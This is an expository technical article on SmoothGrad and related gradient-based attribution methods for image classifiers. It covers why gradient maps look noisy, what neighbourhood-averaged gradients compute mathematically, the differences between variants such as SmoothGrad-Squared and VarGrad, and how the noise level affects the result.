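# SmoothGrad and related neighbourhood-averaged gradient attributions: noise level, number of samples and robustness

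## Gradient maps of image classifiers and why they look noisy

SmoothGrad is a technique for explaining the output of an image classifier. An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "gazelle" or "goblet". Like related techniques, SmoothGrad produces an attribution map, which scores each input pixel by its importance to the classifier's output. People usually view the map as a heat map beside the picture and use it to check whether the classifier relies on sensible evidence. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a model that separated wolves from husky dogs by the snow in the background.

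The simplest attribution map of this family is the gradient map, which takes little compute and usually looks like static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed reducing the static by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the static is, which researchers still disagree about.

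### The gradient map

A classifier computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ from an image $x$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where similar images lie close together.

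The partial derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when the number $x_i$ changes and all the others stay fixed. If it equals 0.5, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005; if it is negative, the score falls. The gradient map collects all these derivatives for one class:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes the whole gradient map in one backward pass. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the first-order approximation of the new score is $S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. The map's entries are therefore the coefficients of the linear model that best approximates the classifier very close to this image.

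Displaying the map requires further choices. Each pixel has three signed derivatives, for red, green and blue, and a common method keeps the largest of their absolute values. Dropping the sign loses information, but Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of this work. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce derivatives of opposite sign, even though both images belong to the same class. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have derivatives so large that the rest of the map would otherwise look almost black.

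Even after this treatment, the typical map is disappointing. In their example, a map for the class "gazelle", the bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out, and many seem to be scattered at random across the image.

"Noise" is a loose word for the irregular look of a gradient map. The computation is deterministic, so the same model and image always give the same map, and the irregularity needs an explanation other than randomness.

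### Linear regions and shattered gradients

Most of the classifiers in this literature alternate linear operations with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). For any image, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network reduces to one linear formula, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and its gradient is the constant array $w$. A part of input space where this holds is called a linear region. In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) write a visual classifier in this form, with a separate set of weights for each region.

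At the border between two regions, the score is continuous but the gradient jumps. For example, the single-input network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 below 0, 1 between 0 and 1, and −1 above 1. Its output is 0.99 at both x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, but the slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so a gradient map computed at one would be a poor guide to the other.

Smilkov and colleagues showed the same effect in a real classifier. They added a small random perturbation (standard deviation 0.01) to one image and moved in a straight line from the original to the altered version. A person could not tell the two ends apart, and the model classified every image on the line correctly. But the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. They conjectured that the visible noise comes from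 "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". This conjecture remains a standard reason for smoothing. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives it for maps of a related kind.

The gradient can jump more often in deeper networks, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs for networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, in which each value stays near the last. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. They called such gradients shattered.

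The plots can be explained by counting active paths through the network, meaning paths on which every unit is on. A gradient is a sum over these paths. Suppose that each input switches on half the units in a layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common, as would be expected if units switched on independently at random. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $1/2^L$ of the paths is then active for one input and $1/4^L$ for both. The correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these fractions, $1/2^L$, which is below one in a thousand at ten layers.

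Most later image classifiers are residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. The correlation decays far more slowly in these networks, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ when they also use batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values). For 100 layers, the theory of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on a scaling factor, whereas a plain network's is indistinguishable from zero.

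These results hold for untrained networks with random weights, and according to the paper, training should reduce the shattering. They also describe how the gradient changes from one input to another, whereas speckle is variation between neighbouring pixels in a single map. The two need not occur together. For example, a purely linear classifier has a single region, so its gradient is the same at every input, but its map is grainy if its weights are.

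Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that in data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, sharp transitions in the network's function appear as fine spatial grain in its gradient map. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded their ReLU was, and measured the average spatial frequency of each map, which is higher when the grain is finer. On three image datasets, the maps became smoother as the ReLU became more rounded. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average frequency fell by about half, from 0.390 to 0.202 in the paper's units. Network depth had little effect on it, which fits poorly with the idea that shattering alone causes the noise.

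Max-pooling layers also contribute to the noise. They keep only the largest of a small group of values, so a tiny change can move the gradient from one pixel to its neighbour. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured a jump in the gradient's high-frequency content at each such layer and found less of this content in networks that average the values instead. Differentiation also amplifies fine detail. The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so a ripple ten times finer has a derivative ten times as large. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states as a theorem that the gradient acts as a high-pass filter.

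### The speckle as a true description of the model

All of this is compatible with the noisy map being accurate. The classifier may really depend on scattered single pixels. Smilkov and colleagues raised this possibility and said that it could not be ruled out in advance.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) objected that a series of methods rested on explanations nobody had rigorously verified, and tried to refute the explanation that gradient maps are noisy but truthful. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a patch of 10 by 10 random pixels, and trained a network on these images. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps were consistently nonzero in the patch. The paper concludes that gradient maps can be untruthful, though it adds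 that not all of the noise necessarily corresponds to irrelevant features.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because a patch that is irrelevant to the task can still affect the model's output. If changing a patch pixel changes the score, a nonzero derivative correctly reflects that dependence, even if the dependence is useless for the task. Kim and colleagues go on to propose a similar explanation, in which networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which then pass through the ReLUs and produce nonzero gradients.

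Comparisons between models also suggest that much of the speckle comes from the network. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the classifier. *SAM* (2020) found that classifiers trained this way have gradient maps with visible structure, such as the outline of a goblet, without any averaging, while ordinary classifiers have speckled maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also reports noisy, diffuse maps for normally trained models and sparser ones after adversarial training. The formula for the map is the same in both cases, and only the model differs. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the speckle reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, and that a method that removes it describes a smoother substitute for the model.

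So the gradient map accurately measures the effect of vanishingly small changes to the image, but it is less clear whether that effect is what people using the map want to know.

### Local and global attribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local from global attributions. A local attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. A global attribution describes how much each feature contributed to the output, compared with a reference input in which the feature is absent. This reference input is called the baseline, and for images it is often all black.

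Their example is a formula for the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment is the better place for the next dollar. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the order given by the derivatives, though both rankings are correct.

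In a linear model like this one, multiplying each derivative by the feature's distance from the baseline gives that feature's contribution to the change in output from the baseline. This can fail in a network with many linear regions, because the derivative at the image may be quite different from the derivatives between the baseline and the image.

### Integrated Gradients, completeness and saturation

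Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore collect the derivatives along the whole way. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ and multiplies the result by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

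A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point costs one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

The method's main attraction is completeness: the attributions of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the score of the image and that of the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proves this in a few lines by treating the score along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone. By the chain rule, the derivative of this function is the sum over all pixels of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the score's partial derivative with respect to pixel $i$ at that point. Integrating it from 0 to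 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals the difference between the two end scores. Completeness is also a practical check, because if the computed attributions don't add up to the score difference, the integral should be approximated with more points.

Completeness does not specify how to divide the total among the features, and the division depends on the baseline. For the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to the second. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ also means that a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, so a black object gets no attribution with a black baseline.

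A global attribution can also rank features in the opposite order from their local weights. Akhtar and Jalwana consider two features whose weights are 1 and 4 near the baseline of zero, but 4 and 1 in the region that contains the input, (1.5, 1.5). The first two thirds of the line from the baseline to the input lies in the region near the baseline. Integrating the gradient along this line therefore attributes 3 to the first feature and 4.5 to the second (the paper prints 3.5 and 6.5, in the same order), although the first has four times the weight of the second at the input. They regard this as a defect, but it correctly describes the features' contributions relative to zero.

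Integrated Gradients does handle saturation, a failure of the gradient map unrelated to speckle. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x does not matter, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is exactly f(2) − f(0). If the slope at the corner is taken as 0, a discrete sum gives 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300.

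Image classifiers can saturate in the same way. Once the evidence for a class is overwhelming, small changes in that evidence barely affect the score, so the pixels most responsible for the classification may have small derivatives.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over random points near the image to even out their jumps between linear regions. Integrated Gradients and the other path-integral methods instead average gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, to recover contributions that gradients miss where the score is flat.

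## What averaging gradients over a neighbourhood computes

A SmoothGrad map is the gradient map of a different model, whose score for an image is the original classifier's average score over noisy versions of that image. This holds only for the average of signed gradients. Several common variants take absolute values or squares, so their output is generally not the gradient of any model.

### The algorithm

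To explain the score of class $c$ for an image $x$, SmoothGrad takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of samples n.
2. Make n copies of the image and add to every number in every copy an independent random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient map of each noisy copy, always for the same class $c$, even if the classifier would now prefer another class.
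4. Average the n maps entry by entry.

As a formula,

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, meaning that the noise on each pixel is independent and equally strong. The method needs no retraining and no change to the network. Step 3 can also use another attribution method in place of the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues averaged maps from Integrated Gradients and from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, and found both more coherent to the eye. The theory below is about plain gradients.

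For example, the slope of the single-input network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) changes from 1 to −1 at x = 1. With σ = 0.1, about 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0.99 fall below 1 and 46% fall above it, so the average slope is about 0.08. At x = 1.01 the proportions swap and the average is about −0.08. The plain gradients at these two points differ by 2, but the averages differ by only about 0.16.

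### The gradient of the smoothed model

As n grows, the average approaches its expected value, which is an integral over all possible noise arrays $t$, weighted by the Gaussian density $\phi_\sigma$:

$$\mathbb E[M_c(x+\varepsilon)] = \int M_c(x+t)\,\phi_\sigma(t)\,dt$$

An integral of this form is a convolution, a moving weighted average, so the infinite-sample SmoothGrad map is the gradient convolved with a Gaussian. (Convolution is usually defined with $x-t$ instead of $x+t$, but the result is the same here because the Gaussian is symmetric.)

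It is also the gradient of the smoothed model, $\bar S_c(x) = \mathbb E[S_c(x+\varepsilon)]$. To see this, move pixel $i$ by a small amount $h$, writing $e_i$ for the array that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed score then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\bar S_c(x+he_i)-\bar S_c(x)}{h} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{S_c(x+\varepsilon+he_i)-S_c(x+\varepsilon)}{h}\right]$$

As $h$ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the partial derivative of the smoothed model. The fraction inside the brackets becomes the partial derivative of the original model at the noisy image. If the limit can move inside the expectation, then

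$$\frac{\partial \bar S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) derives SmoothGrad in this way, as a random-sampling estimate of a "mollified" network, meaning one convolved with a narrow bump to round off its corners.

A SmoothGrad map describes the smoothed model, which is a different function from the classifier. In the single-input example, the original output at x = 1 is exactly 1, while the smoothed output with σ = 0.1 is about 0.92, because noise in either direction lowers the output and averaging therefore rounds off the peak.

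SmoothGrad's convolution is over the space of images, not the pixels of one map, so it does not blur the map. It removes fine-grained variation only to the extent that the variation differs between noisy copies of the image. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every copy, so SmoothGrad reproduces the weights exactly at any noise level, including their fine-grained variation.

### When derivative and average can change places

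Moving the limit inside the expectation needs justification, and the conditions in the literature vary. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) assumes that the function has a continuous gradient and that the gradient's average length under the noise is finite. ReLU networks don't meet the first condition because their gradients are discontinuous.

A weaker condition is enough to move the limit inside the expectation. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so its gradient has a maximum length $L$. Because the score is continuous, moving one pixel by $h$ changes it by at most $L|h|$, and the fraction inside the expectation always lies between $-L$ and $L$. The dominated convergence theorem then applies, provided that the gradient exists at almost every noisy image, which it does because the borders between regions have no volume. *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth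 Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing* (2025) uses the same fact for non-smooth functions in general, namely that Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on a point without a gradient.

The averaged gradient equals the gradient of the smoothed model only if the original model is continuous. Take a model that outputs 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0 for any number of samples. But the smoothed model is an S-shaped curve whose slope at x = 0 is about 4 when σ = 0.1. The same failure would affect a classifier that outputs only a class label, or a network that rounds its internal values. The class scores of ordinary ReLU networks have no jumps, so they avoid this problem.

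### The slope of a linear fit

The gradient of the smoothed model can also be written without any gradient of the classifier. Writing $u$ for the noisy image $x+\varepsilon$, the smoothed score is $\int S_c(u)\,\phi_\sigma(u-x)\,du$, in which $x$ appears only in the Gaussian. Differentiating the Gaussian gives

$$\nabla \bar S_c(x) = \int S_c(u)\,\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\,\phi_\sigma(u-x)\,du = \frac{\mathbb E[\varepsilon\, S_c(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}$$

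*Reflected Anchored Langevin Algorithms* (2026) justifies this kind of differentiation for functions that grow at most linearly, as ReLU networks do. This expression equals the average gradient, a result known as Stein's lemma. Because the noise has mean zero, the numerator is the covariance between the noise and the score. A pixel's attribution is therefore high when the score tends to rise as noise brightens that pixel.

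Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, state the result for Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ. Their Theorem 1 says that, for a noisy input $a \sim \mathcal N(x,\Sigma)$,

$$\mathbb E[\nabla S_c(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, S_c(a)\big)$$

and that a method called C-LIME has the same expected output. (The version of Stein's lemma they quote requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The model with a jump meets this requirement and violates the formula, so the theorem needs continuity as well.)

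C-LIME is a simplified form of LIME, an explanation method that perturbs an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. C-LIME uses Gaussian noise and an ordinary linear regression, with no weighting of the samples and no penalty on large coefficients. It chooses the intercept $b$ and the slopes $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[(S_c(a) - b - w\cdot(a-x))^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb E[S_c(a)]$, the smoothed score. Doing the same for $w$ gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, S_c(a))$, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the theorem's formula. In one dimension, this is the usual rule that a regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance. The best linear fit to the noisy points is therefore the tangent to the smoothed model at $x$.

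We can check this with a single ReLU at x = 0 and σ = 1. Half the noisy points have slope 0 and half have slope 1, so the average gradient is ½. The covariance of ε and ReLU(ε) is half the variance of ε, or ½, and dividing it by the variance, which is 1, also gives ½.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small neural networks with ten units per hidden layer, trained on simulated data with two features, company bankruptcies with 15 features and online shopping sessions with 11. The distance between the two methods' explanations shrank as the number of samples grew, and was small by about 100 samples. For photographs, the equivalence is mainly of theoretical interest, because a regression with 150,528 slopes and an intercept needs at least 150,529 samples for a unique solution, while SmoothGrad gets a complete gradient from each sample.

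SmoothGrad is also the exact solution of a fitting problem at any finite n. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit a linear model by matching slopes instead of outputs. They look for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon_k) - w\big\|^2$$

The mean of the n gradients minimises the loss, and this mean is the SmoothGrad map for those samples. Fitting outputs instead of gradients gives C-LIME, which agrees with SmoothGrad only in expectation.

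Their framework covers eight explanation methods, which differ in their neighbourhood and measure of misfit. The gradient map is the limit of SmoothGrad as σ goes to zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also matches slopes, but its neighbourhood consists of darkened versions of the image, made by multiplying every pixel by the same random number between 0 and 1. On this view, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients disagree because they fit the same network over different sets of images. A hybrid called SmoothTaylor connects the two methods.

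Han and colleagues derive a general limit from this, which they call a no free lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits a nonlinear model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear function. So a map can only be best for a particular set of images, which σ determines in SmoothGrad.

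### Absolute values, squares and variances

Many pictures described as SmoothGrad maps do not show the signed average. Let $G_i$ be the derivative for pixel $i$ at a random noisy copy. At least five quantities are in use:

| Variant | Formula | Pixel A: always −0.5 | Pixel B: +1 or −1, equally often | Pixel C: 2 in a quarter of copies, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | $\mathbb E[G_i]$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
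| Absolute value after averaging | $\lvert\mathbb E[G_i]\rvert$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value before averaging | $\mathbb E\lvert G_i\rvert$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | $\mathbb E[G_i^2]$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| VarGrad | $\mathbb E[(G_i-\mathbb E[G_i])^2]$ | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Pixel B scores lowest if the absolute value comes after averaging and highest if it comes before. The published formula averages the signed maps, so an absolute value taken for display comes last. A program that converts each map to a heat map before averaging computes a different quantity, but its user may not notice because both results are non-negative and look alike.

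SmoothGrad-Squared, which has done well in some tests that delete the top-ranked pixels, averages the squares of the derivatives. VarGrad is their variance. The two are related by a simple identity. Write $m$ for the mean $\mathbb E[G_i]$ and expand the variance:

$$\mathbb E[(G_i-m)^2] = \mathbb E[G_i^2] - 2m\,\mathbb E[G_i] + m^2 = \mathbb E[G_i^2] - m^2$$

Therefore

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[G_i^2]}_{\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}} = \underbrace{(\mathbb E[G_i])^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad, squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(G_i)}_{\text{VarGrad}}$$

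The same algebra holds for a finite sample if the variance divides by n rather than n − 1. Despite its name, SmoothGrad-Squared is thus the square of SmoothGrad plus the variance of the derivatives, the variation that SmoothGrad averages away. If the standard deviation of the derivatives is much larger than the magnitude of their mean, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are nearly the same map.

In the slope-matching fit of Han and colleagues, the signed average of the gradients gives the best linear model, and its misfit is the sum of the gradient variances over all pixels. VarGrad maps these variances, so it shows where the linear model fits poorly.

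Which of these maps could be the gradient of some model? If the first two entries of a map are the derivatives of a single function with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$, then the derivative of the first entry with respect to $x_2$ must equal the derivative of the second with respect to $x_1$, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The function $S = x_1^2x_2$ is enough to test all five variants. Its derivatives at a noisy point are

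$$G_1 = 2(x_1+\varepsilon_1)(x_2+\varepsilon_2), \qquad G_2 = (x_1+\varepsilon_1)^2$$

The signed averages are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2+\sigma^2$. Their cross-derivatives both equal $2x_1$, as a gradient requires. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the entries are $4(x_1^2+\sigma^2)(x_2^2+\sigma^2)$ and $x_1^4+6\sigma^2x_1^2+3\sigma^4$. At the point $(1, -1)$, their cross-derivatives are $-8(1+\sigma^2)$ and $4+12\sigma^2$, which have opposite signs at every noise level. For VarGrad, the cross-derivatives at this point are $-8\sigma^2$ and $8\sigma^2$. Taking the absolute value after averaging gives $-2$ and $2$, and taking it before averaging gives a negative number and $2$. So only the signed average is guaranteed to be the gradient of a model.

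The other variants can still be useful. A large mean square indicates that the score is sensitive to a pixel somewhere in the neighbourhood, in either direction, and for photographs the direction may mean little. But Han and colleagues point out that unsigned maps cannot recover a model's negative weights, even when the model is linear. They therefore fail the framework's basic requirement that an explanation should reproduce the model when the model is simple enough.

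*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory attributions when its settings change. For example, take the function $x_1^2x_2$ at the point (1, 0). The squared scores for the first and second inputs are 8 and 10 when the noise level σ is 1, but 80 and 73 when σ = 2, so the ranking reverses. The signed averages are 0 and $1+\sigma^2$, so their order stays the same. For other functions, the order of the signed averages can also change, because each σ defines a different smoothed model.

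### Whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the convolution identity: SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They expand the gradient at the noisy image as a Taylor series around the original and average each term. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, and the even powers leave a series of higher derivatives. For a model with one input and gradient $g$, it is

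$$\mathbb E[g(x+\varepsilon)] = g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,g''(x) + \frac{1}{2!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^2 g''''(x) + \dots$$

Read term by term, this looks like the original gradient with extra material added, and higher derivatives are usually rougher than the function they come from. But the terms have to be summed. Suppose that the gradient is a ripple, $g(x) = \cos(\omega x)$. Each pair of derivatives multiplies it by $-\omega^2$, so the series becomes

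$$\cos(\omega x)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2}\right)^2 - \dots\right) = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\cos(\omega x)$$

With $\sigma\omega = 2$, the terms in the bracket are 1, −2, 2, −1.33, 0.67 and so on, which sum to 0.14. The series therefore gives a ripple of the same shape and about a seventh of the height, exactly as convolution with a Gaussian does. Where the series is valid, it is another way of writing the smoothing, so it cannot be evidence against smoothing.

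The series is not valid for ReLU networks. Every derivative of the gradient is zero inside a linear region, so the series would leave the gradient unchanged at any σ. In the single-input example, it would give a slope of 1 at x = 0.99, where the true average is 0.08. Noise moves some samples into the next region, and the derivatives at x contain no information about the gradient there.

The claim is therefore wrong for the infinite-sample average, which has derivatives of every order even if the network's gradient jumps, but a version of it holds for finite samples. If the same n noise arrays are reused for every image, the SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the average of n shifted copies of the network. This average is still piecewise linear. Its gradient jumps at up to n times as many borders as the network's, but crossing one copy's border changes it by only 1/n of the original jump.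 A practical SmoothGrad map therefore changes in small steps that approximate a smooth function.

Seo and colleagues' second conclusion, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score, holds up better. Adding a linear function to the score shifts the gradient by the same amount at every noisy copy, so the variance doesn't change. A linear classifier therefore has a VarGrad map of zeros, however large its weights. VarGrad depends on how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not on its value at the image itself. This is a good reason not to read VarGrad as a cleaner version of the gradient map.

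### Other neighbourhoods

The derivation depends little on the noise being Gaussian. Agarwal and colleagues define SmoothGrad for any sampling distribution, and the derivative and average can also be exchanged when the noise is uniform over a ball around the image, as in some robustness certificates. The average gradient over the ball is then the gradient of the score averaged over the ball. For a one-dimensional input and radius $r$, this average is the finite difference $\big(S(x+r)-S(x-r)\big)/(2r)$.

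However, the link to linear regression holds in general only for Gaussian noise. For $S(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, Gaussian noise gives an average slope and a regression slope of $3\sigma^2$, while uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives an average slope of 1 and a regression slope of 0.6. A LIME-style fit and a SmoothGrad map that use the same uniform noise therefore converge to different values.

For images, the choice between a ball and a Gaussian matters less than it would in two dimensions. An image with 150,528 dimensions has Gaussian noise whose length is almost always close to 388σ, which is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a ball in so many dimensions lies just under its surface, so a ball of radius 388σ puts its samples at about the same distance from the image as the Gaussian does. In both cases the samples lie in a thin shell around the image,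 and the average includes practically no points very close to it.

Zhou and colleagues generalise further by sampling from one distribution and weighting each gradient so that the average converges to the convolution with another, called the kernel. The kernel determines the limit, and the sampling distribution determines how fast the average converges. Besides the Gaussian, they construct four kernels, including a rectangular one, which corresponds to uniform noise, and one they call Poisson, which has the shape of the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Under Cauchy noise, the average gradient of a ReLU network is finite because the gradient is bounded, but the average score may not exist because extreme noise is too common. In that case, the smoothed model can be defined only through differences between scores.

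Noise can also go on the network instead of the image. In NoiseGrad, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) multiply every weight by an independent random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_W$, compute the gradient map of the original image under the altered network, and average over $M$ such networks:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\partial S_c(x;\,W\odot\eta_j)}{\partial x}, \qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma_W^2 I)$$

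Here $W$ denotes the trained weights and $\odot$ entrywise multiplication. The result is the exact gradient of the average score of the $M$ networks, which is the gradient map of an ensemble. They present the noise as a crude approximation to sampling from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over networks compatible with the training data.

Their motive was a different explanation of why SmoothGrad works. They observed that the usual noise levels of 10% to 20% are large enough to push images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They hypothesised that SmoothGrad helps by collecting gradients from the boundary, where the output is steepest, as well as by averaging out jumps. Whether this can be right depends on which output is differentiated. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ contains a factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times larger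 at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.99$, so noisy copies near the boundary could dominate the average. The gradient of a raw class score lacks this factor.

Bykov and colleagues recommend raising $\sigma_W$ until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy and a chance level of 10%, this means stopping when accuracy falls to 86%. The rule requires a labelled test set, but not a judgement of how the maps look.

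Zhou and colleagues describe SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad as the same smoothing applied to different variables, but smoothing over weights does not guarantee smoothness over images. For example, ReLU(w·x) with a single positive weight has a corner at x = 0, where its gradient jumps. Multiplying w by noise changes the slope, but as long as w stays positive, the corner and the jump in the averaged gradient remain at x = 0. Noise on x removes the jump. If the unit also has a bias, noise on the weights moves the corner and spreads out the jump.

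FusionGrad combines SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, averaging over $N$ noisy images and $M$ noisy networks. Bykov and colleagues suggest halving both noise levels and using ten samples of each, which comes to 100 gradients if every image is paired with every network. They compared the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where the evidence for the class has to lie on or near the digit, and scored how well the top-ranked pixels fell within the digit's marked area. The plain gradient scored 0.73, SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad both scored 0.83, and FusionGrad scored 0.84, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05. Most of the gain on this measure came from averaging, and it made little difference whether the noise was added to the image or the weights.

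## What the noise level keeps and removes

With infinitely many samples, the SmoothGrad map for a given class depends only on the model, the image and the noise level σ. Very weak noise gives the plain gradient map, and very strong noise gives a map that hardly depends on the image. Between these extremes, σ determines how fast the score must vary with the pixel values for averaging to cancel the variation.

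### Too little noise

The gradient is constant within a linear region, so noisy copies that stay in the image's region all have the same gradient map, and averaging them changes nothing. In the single-input example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), the slope is 1 at x = 0.99, which is 0.01 below a border. With σ = 0.002, fewer than one copy in a million crosses the border, and the average slope is still 1. With σ = 0.01, 16% of copies cross and the average falls to 0.68. With σ = 0.1, it falls to 0.08.

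The same calculation works for one flat border in the space of images, however many pixels there are, because only the noise perpendicular to the border can move a copy across it, and that component is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. But a deep network has many borders. If a thousand of them lie 3σ from the image, only 0.13% of copies cross any given border, but 74% cross at least one if the crossings are independent.

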